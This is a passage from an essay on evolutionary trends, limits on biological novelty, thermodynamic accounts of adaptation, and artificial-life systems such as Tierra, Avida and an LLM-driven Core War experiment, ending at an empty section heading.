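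Daniel McShea proposed tests to distinguish passive trends from driven ones. He calls a trend passive if lineages change in various directions and the group merely spreads, and driven if most lineages change the same way.

| What to examine | Expected in a passive trend | Expected in a driven trend |
|---|---|---|
| The group's lowest value | Stays where it was | Usually rises |
| A subgroup far from the wall | Values spread evenly to both sides | Values lean the same way as in the whole group |
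| Ancestors and their descendants | Increases and decreases about equally common | Increases more common |

Horses used to be the textbook case of a driven trend in size. The palaeontologist Bruce MacFadden found that they hardly changed in size for the first 35 million years of their history, and that afterwards some lineages grew larger, some stayed the same and some shrank. If only a dwarf lineage had survived, nobody would have seen a trend towards large horses.

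For life as a whole, the first test favours Gould because bacteria are still here, but it isn't conclusive, since something could push other lineages upwards without affecting bacteria. Gould also overstates a supporting point when he says that life consisted only of single cells for five-sixths of its history. That fraction fits the appearance of large animals, but the red alga reduces it to about two-thirds.

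Payne and colleagues provide evidence against the simplest passive account. If size on a logarithmic scale spread like a random walk, the maximum would grow with the square root of time, so half of the 16 orders of magnitude would have come in the first quarter of life's history. Instead, most of the growth came in two late bursts. Knoll and Bambach (2000), in *Directionality in the history of life*, accept that some of life's expansion was passive but see direction in it too. They divide life's history into "megatrajectories", each introducing new kinds of organisms that obtained resources in new ways. They ask whether life diffused away from a left wall or repeatedly scaled a wall on the right, and the two bursts of growth look a lot like the latter.

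Biologists still disagree about what raises maximum complexity. Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, list three candidates. Parts of an organism may come to differ through mutation alone. Harmless but useless structures may accumulate until other parts depend on them. Or selection may favour division of labour as ecosystems fill up. They think all three may operate at different scales. In the first two, selection doesn't favour complexity, so its rise can't be evidence that evolution has complexity as an objective.

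### Repeated designs and empty regions

Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved wings independently, and octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. Biologists call this convergence. If evolution keeps arriving at the same designs, there may be few good ones to find. According to *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans*, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks biological complexity may be close to its limits, with the human brain as the outstanding exception.

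Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two lineages each evolve 20 designs, and 10 are the same. If every design were equally easy to evolve, there would be about 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 possible designs in total. But some are harder to evolve, and both lineages would tend to miss those, so the overlap mostly measures how many easy designs there are. The total can also change, since no lineage could have evolved a wing before there were animals.

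Dera and colleagues looked directly for gaps in the range of shapes among living things. They reduced 944 specimens of 839 living species, from bacteria to trees, to black silhouettes and measured how densely and unevenly each shape fills space. They did the same for 15,389 artificial shapes. Living things took up about 0.04% of the range that the artificial shapes covered. The missing shapes mostly combine compact masses with sparse, very thin appendages, which Dera and colleagues think would be hard to feed, support or grow. The evolution of many-celled organisms reduced the variety of shapes, perhaps because cells have to stick together and cooperate.

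The exact percentage doesn't mean much, because the researchers deliberately adjusted their artificial shapes to push the boundaries outwards. The broader finding, that whole regions of possible shapes contain no living things, is more secure. But silhouettes leave out chemistry, behaviour and internal organs, so the bacteria that evolved to feed on citrate would look the same as their ancestors by this measure.

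### The early appearance of body plans

A phylum is one of the broadest groups of organisms and has its own basic body plan. Molluscs and arthropods are examples. *Origin of the cell nucleus, mitosis and sex* counts 48 living phyla of eukaryotes and estimates that most of them arose within 50 million years of the start of the Cambrian period, which it places about 530 million years ago. Only four arose much later, two of fungi and two of land plants, and the paper attributes this to the difficulty of moving onto land. Mass extinctions never led to new phyla, because some organisms with each major way of life always survived.

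This looks like a search in which the big discoveries came early and later ones filled in details. But some of the pattern comes from how biologists classify organisms. They give the rank of phylum to deep, old divisions, so a group that split off 50 million years ago would be unlikely to get it, however much it changed. Winged flight evolved long after the Cambrian, first in insects and then in vertebrates. It is transformational by Taylor's standard, but it added no phyla.

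Plants don't fit the pattern well either. *Evolution of phenotypic disparity in the plant kingdom* measures how much plants differ in form and firmly rejects the idea that this variety was greatest at the start. Variety rose in episodes, along with new ways of reproducing and growing that let plants move into harsher places. So although animals may have exhausted their body plans early, this isn't a general law of evolution.

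### Whether the number of species has a ceiling

In two 2015 papers, biologists disagreed about whether the number of species is limited. Daniel Rabosky and Allen Hurlbert argued that resources limit how many species a continent can hold. They pointed out that larger, warmer and more productive regions have more species, and that species numbers tend to stay level over long periods and recover after mass extinctions. Luke Harmon and Susan Harrison replied that diversity is "dynamic and unbounded". Introduced species can usually establish themselves in places that already have many species, which suggests those places aren't full.

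Later fossil work supports the idea that diversity has limits, but that those limits can shift. Roger Close and colleagues (2019) counted how many species of non-flying land vertebrates lived together at individual sites. The number grew at most threefold in 300 million years, mostly in two steps. The number of mammal species per site tripled around the time the large dinosaurs died out, then didn't increase for 66 million years. Because these counts are for individual communities, the world's total can still grow if communities become more different from one another.

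Maley accepts that the whole planet must have a ceiling, if only because Earth has a finite number of molecules. He thinks life is far below it, since organisms leave most of the sunlight that reaches Earth unused. Individual groups level off, and then an occasional innovation opens up resources that nothing was using.

Novelty could continue without limit even if the number of species were limited. A world with room for exactly a million species could keep replacing old kinds with new ones, as Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis suggests. Numbers could also grow without producing new kinds of things, since Maley's strings of ones and zeros could multiply and remain strings.

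### Open-endedness as a product of evolution

Several long-standing limits in this history eventually disappeared. Pattee and Sayama (2019) offer a possible explanation in *Evolved Open-Endedness, Not Open-Ended Evolution*. They argue that open-endedness on Earth was more often a result of evolution, which gradually acquired the conditions for it, whereas researchers usually treat it as a property that an evolving system must have from the start. One of their examples is human language, which evolved from simpler forms of communication that could express less. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) develops that example and describes human culture as a recent case of evolved open-endedness.

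The higher mutation rates in some of Lenski's populations and the new unit of selection in snowflake yeast are small examples of this. The reverse can also happen, and may have happened in Lenski's least fit population.

If Pattee and Sayama are right, variation, inheritance and selection aren't enough to guarantee open-ended evolution, since the earliest life had all three. An artificial system with the same ingredients might stay at its initial level of open-endedness for a very long time. Their view also makes a plateau weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because a lineage might evolve a way past the plateau. But a process can become more open-ended many times without becoming unlimited.

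### What a finite record can support

Even a perfect fossil record could not rule out a distant ceiling on the number of species. In a standard model of limited growth, the growth rate is *r*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *N* is the present number of species, *K* is the most that the world can hold and *r* is the growth rate without any limit. If *K* is 100 times *N*, the ceiling slows growth by 1%, which is too little to detect in fossils with gaps of millions of years. The limit would be much easier to detect once *N* reached half of *K*, because growth would then be down by half. The fossils are therefore evidence against a ceiling close to the present number of species, but provide almost no evidence about one far above it.

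The record shows that evolution on Earth, the only planet where we have been able to study it, kept producing new kinds of organisms for close to four billion years. That is enough for both arguments from evolution, because neither requires the novelty to continue forever.

A hidden objective might limit a search by restricting what it produces or by causing it to stop producing anything new. The record also gives critics some support for saying that evolution is limited in the first way. Convergence and the possible shapes that no organism has are fairly good evidence that evolution is restricted in what it produces, whatever the cause. There is no comparable evidence that it has stopped producing anything new. Critics who say that evolution is limited in this second way too would have to explain why animals and trees appeared after about a billion years without larger organisms.

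## The laws of physics as constraint or objective

The laws of physics are the same for every organism, so they are an obvious place to look for a fixed objective of evolution that biologists may have overlooked. If matter with energy flowing through it always tended towards whatever arrangement gives off the most heat, evolution would have a fixed objective, even though natural selection rarely supplies one. Some physicists have proposed similar ideas. Physics could also constrain evolution by making most imaginable organisms impossible and leaving only a finite number of others.

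### Limits and rankings

A physical law can limit what exists without ranking it. Conservation of energy rules out an animal that runs forever without eating, but bacteria, oaks and whales all obey it equally. In the maize experiment, chemistry limited how much protein a kernel could hold, but the breeders supplied the ranking, raising protein in one line and lowering it in another.

Although the laws of physics are fixed, organisms can change some of the limits that later organisms face. In *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution*, Adams, Jacopin and colleagues (2024) point out that the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere constrains life on Earth, although nothing outside the system holds it at that level. Similarly, a cell's membrane restricts where the cell's contents can go, and those contents maintain the membrane.

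### The least heat a bacterium can give off

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, calculated how much heat an organism must release when it copies itself. The basic motions of atoms can run in either direction, but the more entropy (roughly, disorder) a process creates, the less likely it is to reverse. When a bacterium divides, food becomes a second bacterium, and bacteria almost never turn back into food. Division must therefore create enough entropy to make the reversal that unlikely:

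heat released ≥ ln(1 / probability of reversal) − increase in internal entropy

For *E. coli*, England based the probability on the chance that all of a cell's 1.6 billion peptide bonds, which link the amino acids in its proteins, break within the 20 minutes it takes to divide. One such bond normally lasts about 600 years. Even with a generous allowance for the order that building a cell creates, the minimum heat is about 85 units per bond, where one unit is the temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant. The bacterium releases 220 units per bond, less than three times the minimum.

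This doesn't imply that bacteria evolve to release more heat, or less. England treats *E. coli*'s closeness to the minimum heat as a sign that it is well adapted, which is the opposite of what we would expect if evolution maximised heat.

The bound may also apply less widely than it first appeared to. It is usually read as relating heat to the rates at which replicators multiply and decay: each copy must produce at least ln(*g*/*δ*) of entropy, where *g* is the growth rate per individual and *δ* the decay rate. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extends this to a population of *n* replicators and gets ln(*g*/*δ*) + ln *n*. This bound grows without limit as the population grows, although the entropy produced per copy is finite and stays the same. So no replicator can have constant rates per individual for both multiplying and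 reverting to its original ingredients.

Replicators can instead decay into waste, as a dead bacterium does. Growth and decay are then separate processes, and no universal law connects their rates to the heat released. Kolchinsky accepts the general connection between entropy and irreversibility and objects only to this use of it.

### Dissipation-driven adaptation

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) later proposed something closer to a physical objective in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. They think it is meaningless to ask whether a blue whale is fitter than the phytoplankton in the same ocean. They wanted a way to describe how well any clump of matter suits its surroundings, without first deciding what counts as an organism.

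They consider a large number of particles in contact with a heat bath, such as the surrounding water, while an outside force pushes on them in some changing pattern. Starting from the same state, the particles might end up in outcome A or outcome B. The logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's is then the sum of four differences between A and B:

- how many microscopic arrangements count as that outcome, on a logarithmic scale
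- how likely the outcome is to revert to the starting state, also on a logarithmic scale, since low barriers make movement easier in both directions
- how much heat the particles release, on average, on the way there
- how much that heat varies from one occasion to another, which counts against the outcome

If A and B are equal on the first two, the particles are more likely to end up in the one they reach while reliably releasing more heat. Releasing more heat usually requires absorbing more energy from the outside force, and some arrangements do this better than others, just as a spring moves most when shaken at its natural frequency. Perunov and colleagues therefore expect driven matter to pass through arrangements unusually well tuned to whatever is driving it, a process called dissipation-driven adaptation.

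Their simplest example is a particle that can hop left or right over two barriers of equal average height. The force makes the left-hand barrier and the left-hand resting place rise and fall together, so hopping back is equally hard from either side. If the barriers average 10 units of thermal energy and the left one rises and falls by up to 5 units, the particle hops left about 27 times as often as right. A typical hop left releases about 5 units of heat, and a hop right releases none.

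This doesn't give life a quantity to maximise. Perunov and colleagues point out that the outcome with the highest average heat needn't be likely, because the other three terms matter too. A system can also release a lot of heat by cycling through the same states with no net change. And because the heat is released by the particles on the way to an outcome, an organism that formed in this way needn't burn energy quickly afterwards.

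The ranking also changes with the starting state, the temperature, the pattern of the force and the time allowed. Calling the whole sum the score would avoid this, but the sum only measures which outcome is more probable, so saying that evolution maximises it would only mean that likely things tend to happen. Metz and colleagues defined an optimisation principle in a way that excludes such scores, which anyone can assign after seeing the result.

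The argument also does not involve reproduction or inheritance, as Perunov and colleagues stress. It might help explain how organised matter arose before there was anything for natural selection to act on. But it gives no reason to think that, once organisms compete, the ones that release more heat will win.

In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) looked for a general connection between dissipation and how well living things work, and found counterexamples. One is kinesin, a protein that uses the fuel molecule ATP to haul cargo along fibres inside cells. In a model fitted to experimental data, they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar. Dissipation kept rising, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. In a model of a biological clock, the rhythm was most regular at an intermediate level of dissipation.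 They explain that performance also depends on how readily a system moves between its states, which dissipation doesn't measure. These exceptions are inconsistent with a general law, though extra dissipation may still often help.

### Maximum entropy production

According to the principle of maximum entropy production, a system with a steady flow of energy or matter through it, such as the atmosphere, will settle into whichever of its possible steady states produces entropy fastest. *Steady State of a Dissipative Flow-Controlled System* (2009) credits the principle with more than three decades of successful predictions. It appeals to climate researchers because they can use it to predict large-scale behaviour without representing the vast number of processes inside the system.

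Physicists have tried to derive the principle from information theory. *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem* uses E. T. Jaynes's method of choosing the probabilities that assume as little as possible beyond the known constraints. The derivation covers steady states that recur reliably under the same conditions, in systems where flows obey a local conservation law. The paper suggests that it might extend to economies and biological populations that meet these conditions. The 2009 paper derives only a local, conditional version of the principle. Baiesi and Maes are more sceptical. They write that such principles generally hold only close to equilibrium, where flows are proportional to the forces that drive them, and they place the processes of life outside that range.

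Evolution doesn't fit these conditions well. It isn't in a steady state, and it doesn't reliably repeat itself. In Lenski's experiment, for example, only one population evolved to feed on citrate. A mature forest might fit them better for a few centuries.

Even if the living world as a whole maximised entropy production, that principle wouldn't rank the organisms in it. In the earlier example of microbes competing for one resource, a type won if it could survive on less of it than its rivals. Two types with the same birth and death rates at every level of the resource would tie, even if one gave off twice as much heat per offspring. Many different collections of species could also produce entropy at the same rate, and the principle gives no reason to expect one over another.

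### How far away a limit can be

Physics might still restrict evolution by leaving it only a finite number of things to find. Proteins are a good test because the possible ones are easy to count. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and organisms normally use 20 kinds, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible chains of 100 amino acids.

Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, estimated how many sequences life has tried. For an upper limit, they took 10³⁰ bacteria with 10⁴ genes each, and assumed that every gene was unique and changed into a completely new one every year for 4 billion years:

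10³⁰ × 10⁴ × 4 × 10⁹ = 4 × 10⁴³

This estimate is far too high, because most bacteria carry nearly the same genes as their relatives. Even so, it covers only about 3 in every 10⁸⁷ possible sequences. At the same rate, life would need roughly 10⁹⁶ years to try the rest. The number of possible proteins of this length is finite, but that limit has never affected any organism.

Dryden and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion because they think 10¹³⁰ is the wrong comparison. The exact identity of most amino acids in a protein has little effect on its folding or function. If all that matters is whether each one attracts or repels water, there are only 2¹⁰⁰ meaningfully different chains, or about 10³⁰. If only the protein's surface matters, there may be as few as 2³³, or about 10¹⁰. Many proteins also consist of shorter modules. They estimate that life has tried at least 4 × 10²¹ sequences, although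 their stated assumption of one new sequence per species per year among a billion species would give 4 × 10¹⁸. They conclude that life may well have explored every kind of protein that matters, perhaps before complex cells appeared.

*Percolation in protein sequence space* estimates that a medium-sized protein has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences. It adds that natural selection would be unlikely to find working proteins if they were scattered at random, so they probably form a connected network that evolution can cross one mutation at a time. If so, the sequences evolution has tried are clustered around their ancestors, and even a very large number of them may not be a representative sample of all possible sequences.

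How much this matters for novelty depends on whether one counts single proteins or combinations of them. Dryden and colleagues may be right that there are only a few thousand basic protein shapes and that life found them all long ago, but an organism uses many proteins together. With just 1,000 kinds to include or leave out, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. Most would be useless, and nobody knows how many would be useful. Trying a protein once also doesn't settle its value, because one that was worthless to a bacterium three billion years ago might be useful in an animal today.

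### Why a finite system must repeat

A more general argument for a limit doesn't depend on biology. Suppose a system has a finite number of possible states, nothing outside affects it, and its present state completely determines the next. If there are 100 states, then after 100 steps it must have returned to at least one of them. It then has to do what it did before, so it repeats the same loop forever. Random changes could break the loop, but the system would still eventually run out of new states.

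The system repeats whether or not anything in it is selected, so the repetition has nothing to do with hidden objectives. It can also take an extremely long time to occur. A row of 300 cells, each either on or off, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. At a billion steps per second, a computer running since the beginning of the universe would have taken fewer than 10²⁷ steps.

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) divide a system into an "organism" and its environment. The organism's evolution is unbounded if its states, or the rules that change them, go longer without repeating than they could if the organism were isolated. It is innovative if it follows a sequence of states that no isolated organism with a fixed rule could follow. They call evolution open-ended if it meets both conditions.

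They tested this with rows of cells that turn on or off depending on their neighbours. An isolated row of *w* cells must repeat within 2^*w* steps, so a row of seven has at most 128. They let the organism's rule change in three ways and recorded how often the result was open-ended:

| What changes the organism's rule | 3 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Its own state and rule, plus an environment of equal size | 0.02% | 1.06% |
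| The environment alone | 42.47% | 0.7% |
| Chance | 7.42% | 0.0005% |

The second and third methods worked less often as organisms got larger, and produced no open-ended cases in tests with eight cells. The first did better at larger sizes, and in organisms of seven cells its success rate rose to 5.34% when the environment was two and a half times as wide as the organism. Adams and colleagues conclude that rules which depend on an organism's own state are the most promising route to open-endedness. Such rules resemble natural selection when success depends on the population, although nothing in these experiments reproduces or competes.

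Evolution that is "unbounded" in this sense can still repeat eventually. With the first method and two rows of seven cells, the organism, its environment and its 256 possible rules have about 4.2 million joint states. The organism can go well past 128 steps without repeating, but the whole system must repeat within 4.2 million steps. Life on Earth is also part of a larger system, since it receives energy from the Sun. By this definition, its evolution could be unbounded even if the universe as a whole must one day repeat.

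### Whether anyone could list biology's possibilities in advance

All these calculations assume that the possibilities can be specified. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, deny that this can be done for evolution. Physicists first choose the relevant variables, such as position and momentum, which define a space of possible states, and then work out how a system moves through that space. Longo and colleagues argue that in biology the relevant variables are functions and ways of life, and that evolution keeps adding new ones.

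Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that lets a fish float at a constant depth. It evolved from the lungs of early fish, after water got into some of those lungs. Controlling buoyancy then became a function that selection could improve. The bladder also became a place where a worm or bacterium might live, although selection hadn't favoured it for that reason. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder "enables" the worm's evolution but doesn't cause it. They doubt that anyone could list all the new uses that parts of the human body might acquire in the next three million years, or know when such a list was complete. They conclude that no law determines the course of evolution in the way that Newton's laws determine an orbit.

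Kauffman was later somewhat more cautious about this conclusion. *Biocosmology* (2022), which he co-wrote, accepts that one can count the physical possibilities for proteins, but says that one cannot count their functions. It also allows that "no entailing laws" might be too strong, because that claim would rule out any prediction of how many states evolution can create.

Possibilities can be limited even if listing them all is hopeless in practice. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) treats a description of a system as a way of grouping its microscopic states, with states in the same group counting as the same. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten states in 115,975. The number grows very quickly, but for any finite system a long enough list would include every possible description. If the system is also deterministic, it eventually repeats, so one could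 in principle find out which descriptions will ever matter.

Conversely, Palessandro constructs an infinite system in which new variables keep becoming relevant forever, but in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, so anyone can predict all of them. In a second system, a variable becomes relevant only if a corresponding computer program eventually stops. No general method can determine, for every such program, whether it will stop, so nobody can work out in advance which variables will matter, even with a complete list of them and exact laws. This partly vindicates Longo and colleagues, since it shows that knowing the microscopic laws needn't be enough to predict them. But the result requires an infinite system, and biology can't settle whether life on Earth belongs to one.

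If Longo and colleagues are right about functions, nobody could have specified in advance a target for evolution or a score that rewards particular abilities. That supports the claim that evolution has no objective in either sense. But a criterion such as leaving descendants doesn't require a list of abilities, so it applied to the first fish with swim bladders even if nobody could have predicted swim bladders.

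## Artificial worlds where programs need only survive and copy themselves

A programmer can build a world in which leaving descendants is the only criterion for success, without listing any useful abilities in advance. Researchers in artificial life have done this since about 1990 by writing programs that copy themselves, allowing errors in the copying, and letting the copies compete for space in a computer's memory. If the need to reproduce or disappear were enough to explain why life on Earth keeps producing new things, these worlds should keep producing them too.

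### How Tierra works

The best-known of these worlds is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it as a simulated computer running inside a real one, so that nothing that evolves there can escape as a virus. Its memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take short turns running. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, roughly from oldest to youngest, although it deletes programs that keep making errors sooner. Tierra also occasionally flips a random bit, most often while a program is copying itself.

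Ray wrote the first program, which is 80 instructions long and can do nothing except reproduce:

1. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
3. It runs its copying routine, which transfers one instruction at a time into the new block.
4. It splits off the copy, which gets its own processor.

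All this takes a little over 800 steps. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 copies have filled the available memory and the reaper starts removing programs.

Programs can read and run each other's code but cannot overwrite it. A program locates code by searching for the nearest matching marker instead of going to an exact position, so a search can end inside a neighbouring program.

### Parasites and defences

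One kind of parasite arises when a single changed bit makes the marker for the copying routine identical to the marker for the program's end. The program then calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. The offspring have no copying routine and can't reproduce alone, but they can run the routine of a complete program nearby. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, adds that such programs multiply almost twice as fast as their hosts because they have only about half as much to copy.

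Parasites do badly when they become too common. Most of them are then too far from a host to find a copying routine, and their failed searches count as errors, so the reaper removes them sooner. The hosts recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

Hosts also evolved defences. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite later overcame their resistance. *immunity*, a companion page to *parasites*, describes hosts and parasites alternately gaining the advantage.

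Other hosts, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, that code replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with its own, and the processor then made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. The surviving programs were closely related, and some evolved into a shorter, 61-instruction form that could reproduce only beside others like itself. Cheats of 27 instructions then appeared, which sat between two cooperating programs and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

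Ray also tested what parasites do to variety. He started a world with programs of 20 different lengths and switched off mutation. After 30 million steps, only 8 lengths remained. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite.

Ray concludes that the programs "invent their own fitness functions". They only ever had to survive and copy themselves, but each new type changed what the others had to do to reproduce, much as Lenski's bacteria did when they began to release succinate. All of this came from one 80-instruction program, and Ray described the results as open-ended evolution.

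### How Tierra's novelty ran out

Taylor, Bedau and colleagues write in *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report on a 2015 workshop in York, that every run of Tierra eventually produced only new variants that made no difference to selection. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor cites Ray's division of Tierra's innovations into two broad types, ecological solutions (such as parasitism) and optimisations of existing code. Both types are limited because programs can affect each other in so few ways.

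Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured whether the programs became more complex. Length is a poor guide, because a long program may be full of instructions that do nothing. Standish therefore estimated how many different programs behave in the same way:

complexity = *ℓ* − log₃₂ *n*

Here *ℓ* is the program's length and *n* is the number of programs of that length that behave identically. The logarithm has base 32 because Tierra has 32 instructions. If an 80-instruction program has 32²⁰ equivalents, its complexity is 60, as though 20 of its positions could hold any instruction.

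Over 6 billion steps, the longest programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity didn't increase. Ray's original program had a complexity of about 70, the highest of the 26 distinct types that Standish analysed. A program of 397 instructions that appeared halfway through the run had a complexity of only about 34.

In Ray's earliest Tierra experiments, every program got the same amount of processor time, which favoured short ones. Standish had earlier given longer programs proportionally more time, so that length carried no penalty, and then tried settings in between in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*. The best run produced a program almost twice as complex as Ray's within 50 million steps. But it produced its last complex program after 4.1 billion steps, and only simple ones in the remaining 5.9 billion.

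Tierra doesn't score programs, but its designer can push evolution towards short or long programs by changing how it divides processor time among them. A critic could fairly call this a hidden bias, though it isn't an objective in the sense of a target or a score. Neither the bias towards short programs nor its removal produced lasting growth in complexity.

### Avida and the equals function

Avida is a later system with a similar design. Its programs live on a grid, and each newborn program replaces a neighbour or its own parent. Researchers can also reward programs for doing calculations. Richard Lenski, who started the long-term bacterial experiment, used Avida in 2003 to study how complex abilities evolve. *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, his paper with Ofria and colleagues, concentrates on a function called EQU, short for "equals", which compares two strings of 32 bits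 and outputs a 1 wherever they match. With four bits, for example, comparing 1100 and 1010 gives 1001. The only logical operation built into Avida is NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. A program has to combine at least five NANDs to perform EQU.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could only reproduce. In the standard set-up, nine functions earned extra processor time. The two simplest doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. These bonuses multiplied together, so a program that could perform both AND (worth 4) and OR (worth 8) also ran 32 times as fast. Lenski and colleagues then repeated the experiment with fewer rewards:

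| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU, and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler functions went unrewarded, so no particular one was necessary. But it never evolved in the 50 populations where none of the simpler functions were rewarded. Those populations produced more variants, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded.

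Simpler functions helped because EQU reused their code. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. Its parent carried a mutation that had destroyed its ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation, so the route to EQU included a large loss of fitness even with a generous system of rewards.

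Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they set up the experiment to succeed, and reply that evolutionary theory requires the intermediate stages to be useful. That is a good answer for their purpose of showing that natural selection can build complex features. But the rewards are an explicit objective, because the researchers chose nine functions and assigned a reward to each. The successful populations therefore can't show that copying alone leads to complex abilities. The 50 failed populations come closer to testing that, because no program in them earned the reward for EQU. They in effect evolved under selection for copying alone, and they tended to end up with smaller genomes and faster generations.

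Both sides of the dispute can cite this result as support. Lehman and Stanley would expect a single ambitious goal to fail, as it did. A critic can reply that a better set of goals did work.

Avida's rewards can reasonably be compared to foods, like the citrate in Lenski's flasks, up to a point, since programs still had to copy themselves and compete for space. But bacteria can create a new food by releasing waste, while Avida's programs couldn't add a tenth function to the list of rewarded functions, so a program gained nothing from calculating anything else.

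### Selection inside a world and scores from outside

Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* divides evolution into three processes: producing behaviour from a genome, evaluating that behaviour, and reproducing the genome with variations. Each process is intrinsic if it happens within the evolving world and extrinsic if the designer's software does it from outside. The distinction matters to Taylor because only intrinsic processes can themselves evolve.

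A program that breeds the robots that walk farthest is extrinsic in all three respects. Tierra's evaluation is intrinsic, because a program succeeds by reproducing before the reaper deletes it, and its programs also copy themselves. Avida with rewards combines intrinsic and extrinsic features. Even competition between evolving populations can be extrinsic, because the programmer may have fixed the game they play.

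Intrinsic selection can end quickly. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) filled a row of 32 cells with small neural networks, each of which had to balance a pole on a cart. A network died if its pole fell. While it lived, it had some chance at each moment of placing a mutated copy in an empty neighbouring cell. The first 200 or so networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled the row. Deaths then stopped, and births must have stopped too, because a copy needed an empty cell.

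Schmidgall and Hays describe their method as having no reward or objective. Nothing calculates a score, but they decided what would count as death, and the networks evolved to fit that definition closely. In a version of the video game Space Invaders where finishing the game would also end the player's life, the networks shot every alien but one and then dodged its fire. A population can completely satisfy a minimal criterion for survival like this one. Tierra avoids the problem because its reaper keeps deleting programs no matter how well they work.

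### Hintze's model and Taylor's reply

By 2019, researchers had proposed several lists of requirements for open-ended evolution. That year, Arend Hintze published a very simple model in *Open-endedness for the sake of open-endedness* and claimed that it met every requirement. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows its genome, a string of the commands right, left and forward. An agent earns points for every square it crosses, but the more agents cross a square, the fewer points each one earns from it, so agents do best by going where few others go.

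The complexity of the genomes, measured by their compressed size, grew exponentially, and separate runs increasingly diverged from each other. But the agents still only drew paths on a grid, which Hintze agreed was underwhelming. He concluded that researchers should develop better definitions of complexity and diversity, and that evolution is exciting because of the complexity of what it produces, not its openness.

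In a 2020 reply, Taylor disputes that the model meets the requirements, but mainly objects to Hintze's conclusion. Tierra produced complex and varied programs early on, but people were disappointed that the innovation stopped. Reaching some level of complexity and continuing to innovate are different goals, so defining the first more precisely won't explain how to achieve the second.

According to Taylor, the model can produce only exploratory novelty because its scoring formula and the meanings of its genes never change ("left" always means left). An agent's score depends on where other agents go, which encourages continued exploration, but no agent can find a new kind of action that opens up further possibilities. Packard and colleagues similarly call the model's diversity trivial, since the paths differ but are statistically much the same.

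Taylor's argument seems stronger, but Hintze's model is useful because it is so dull. Its score has the form *f*(*x*, *P*), where *x* is an agent and *P* is the population, so the ranking of two agents can change as the population does. Complexity and variety both keep growing by reasonable measures, yet the result is clearly different from life on Earth.

### Language models and Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a simulated memory and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, to write and mutate warriors. In each round, their system evolved a warrior to fight the champions of all earlier rounds, then added the winner to the opponents for later rounds.

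Here an external score determines selection. Each battle has as many points as there are warriors, spread evenly over its length. The warriors still running at any moment share the points for that moment. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. The formula is fixed, but a warrior's score depends on its opponents, which change every round.

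Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie with 283 of them, but on average a single evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 28%. They then ran the multi-round version 96 times from different starting warriors. On average, the champions became better against human-written opponents they had never met, so they were doing more than keeping up with each other.

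The champions of the 96 runs also became more alike in their results against human-written warriors, though their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution in nature. The convergence was weak and visible only across many runs, and would take an exponentially large number of rounds to complete, according to their fitted curve.

When each warrior faced only the previous champion, the system also often produced sets of three that beat each other in a circle. Keeping all the old champions as opponents, for up to ten rounds, reduced the number of these circles by 77%. But the old champions never change, so each new one makes less difference to the competition, which Kumar and colleagues say partly explains why behaviour changed more slowly in later rounds. They suggest letting many warriors evolve side by side, which would be closer to nature, where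 a parasite can survive without defeating every other organism.

Changing opponents therefore don't guarantee growing variety. In this game, they seem to favour a good all-round strategy over a collection of specialists.

### Rival explanations for the stall

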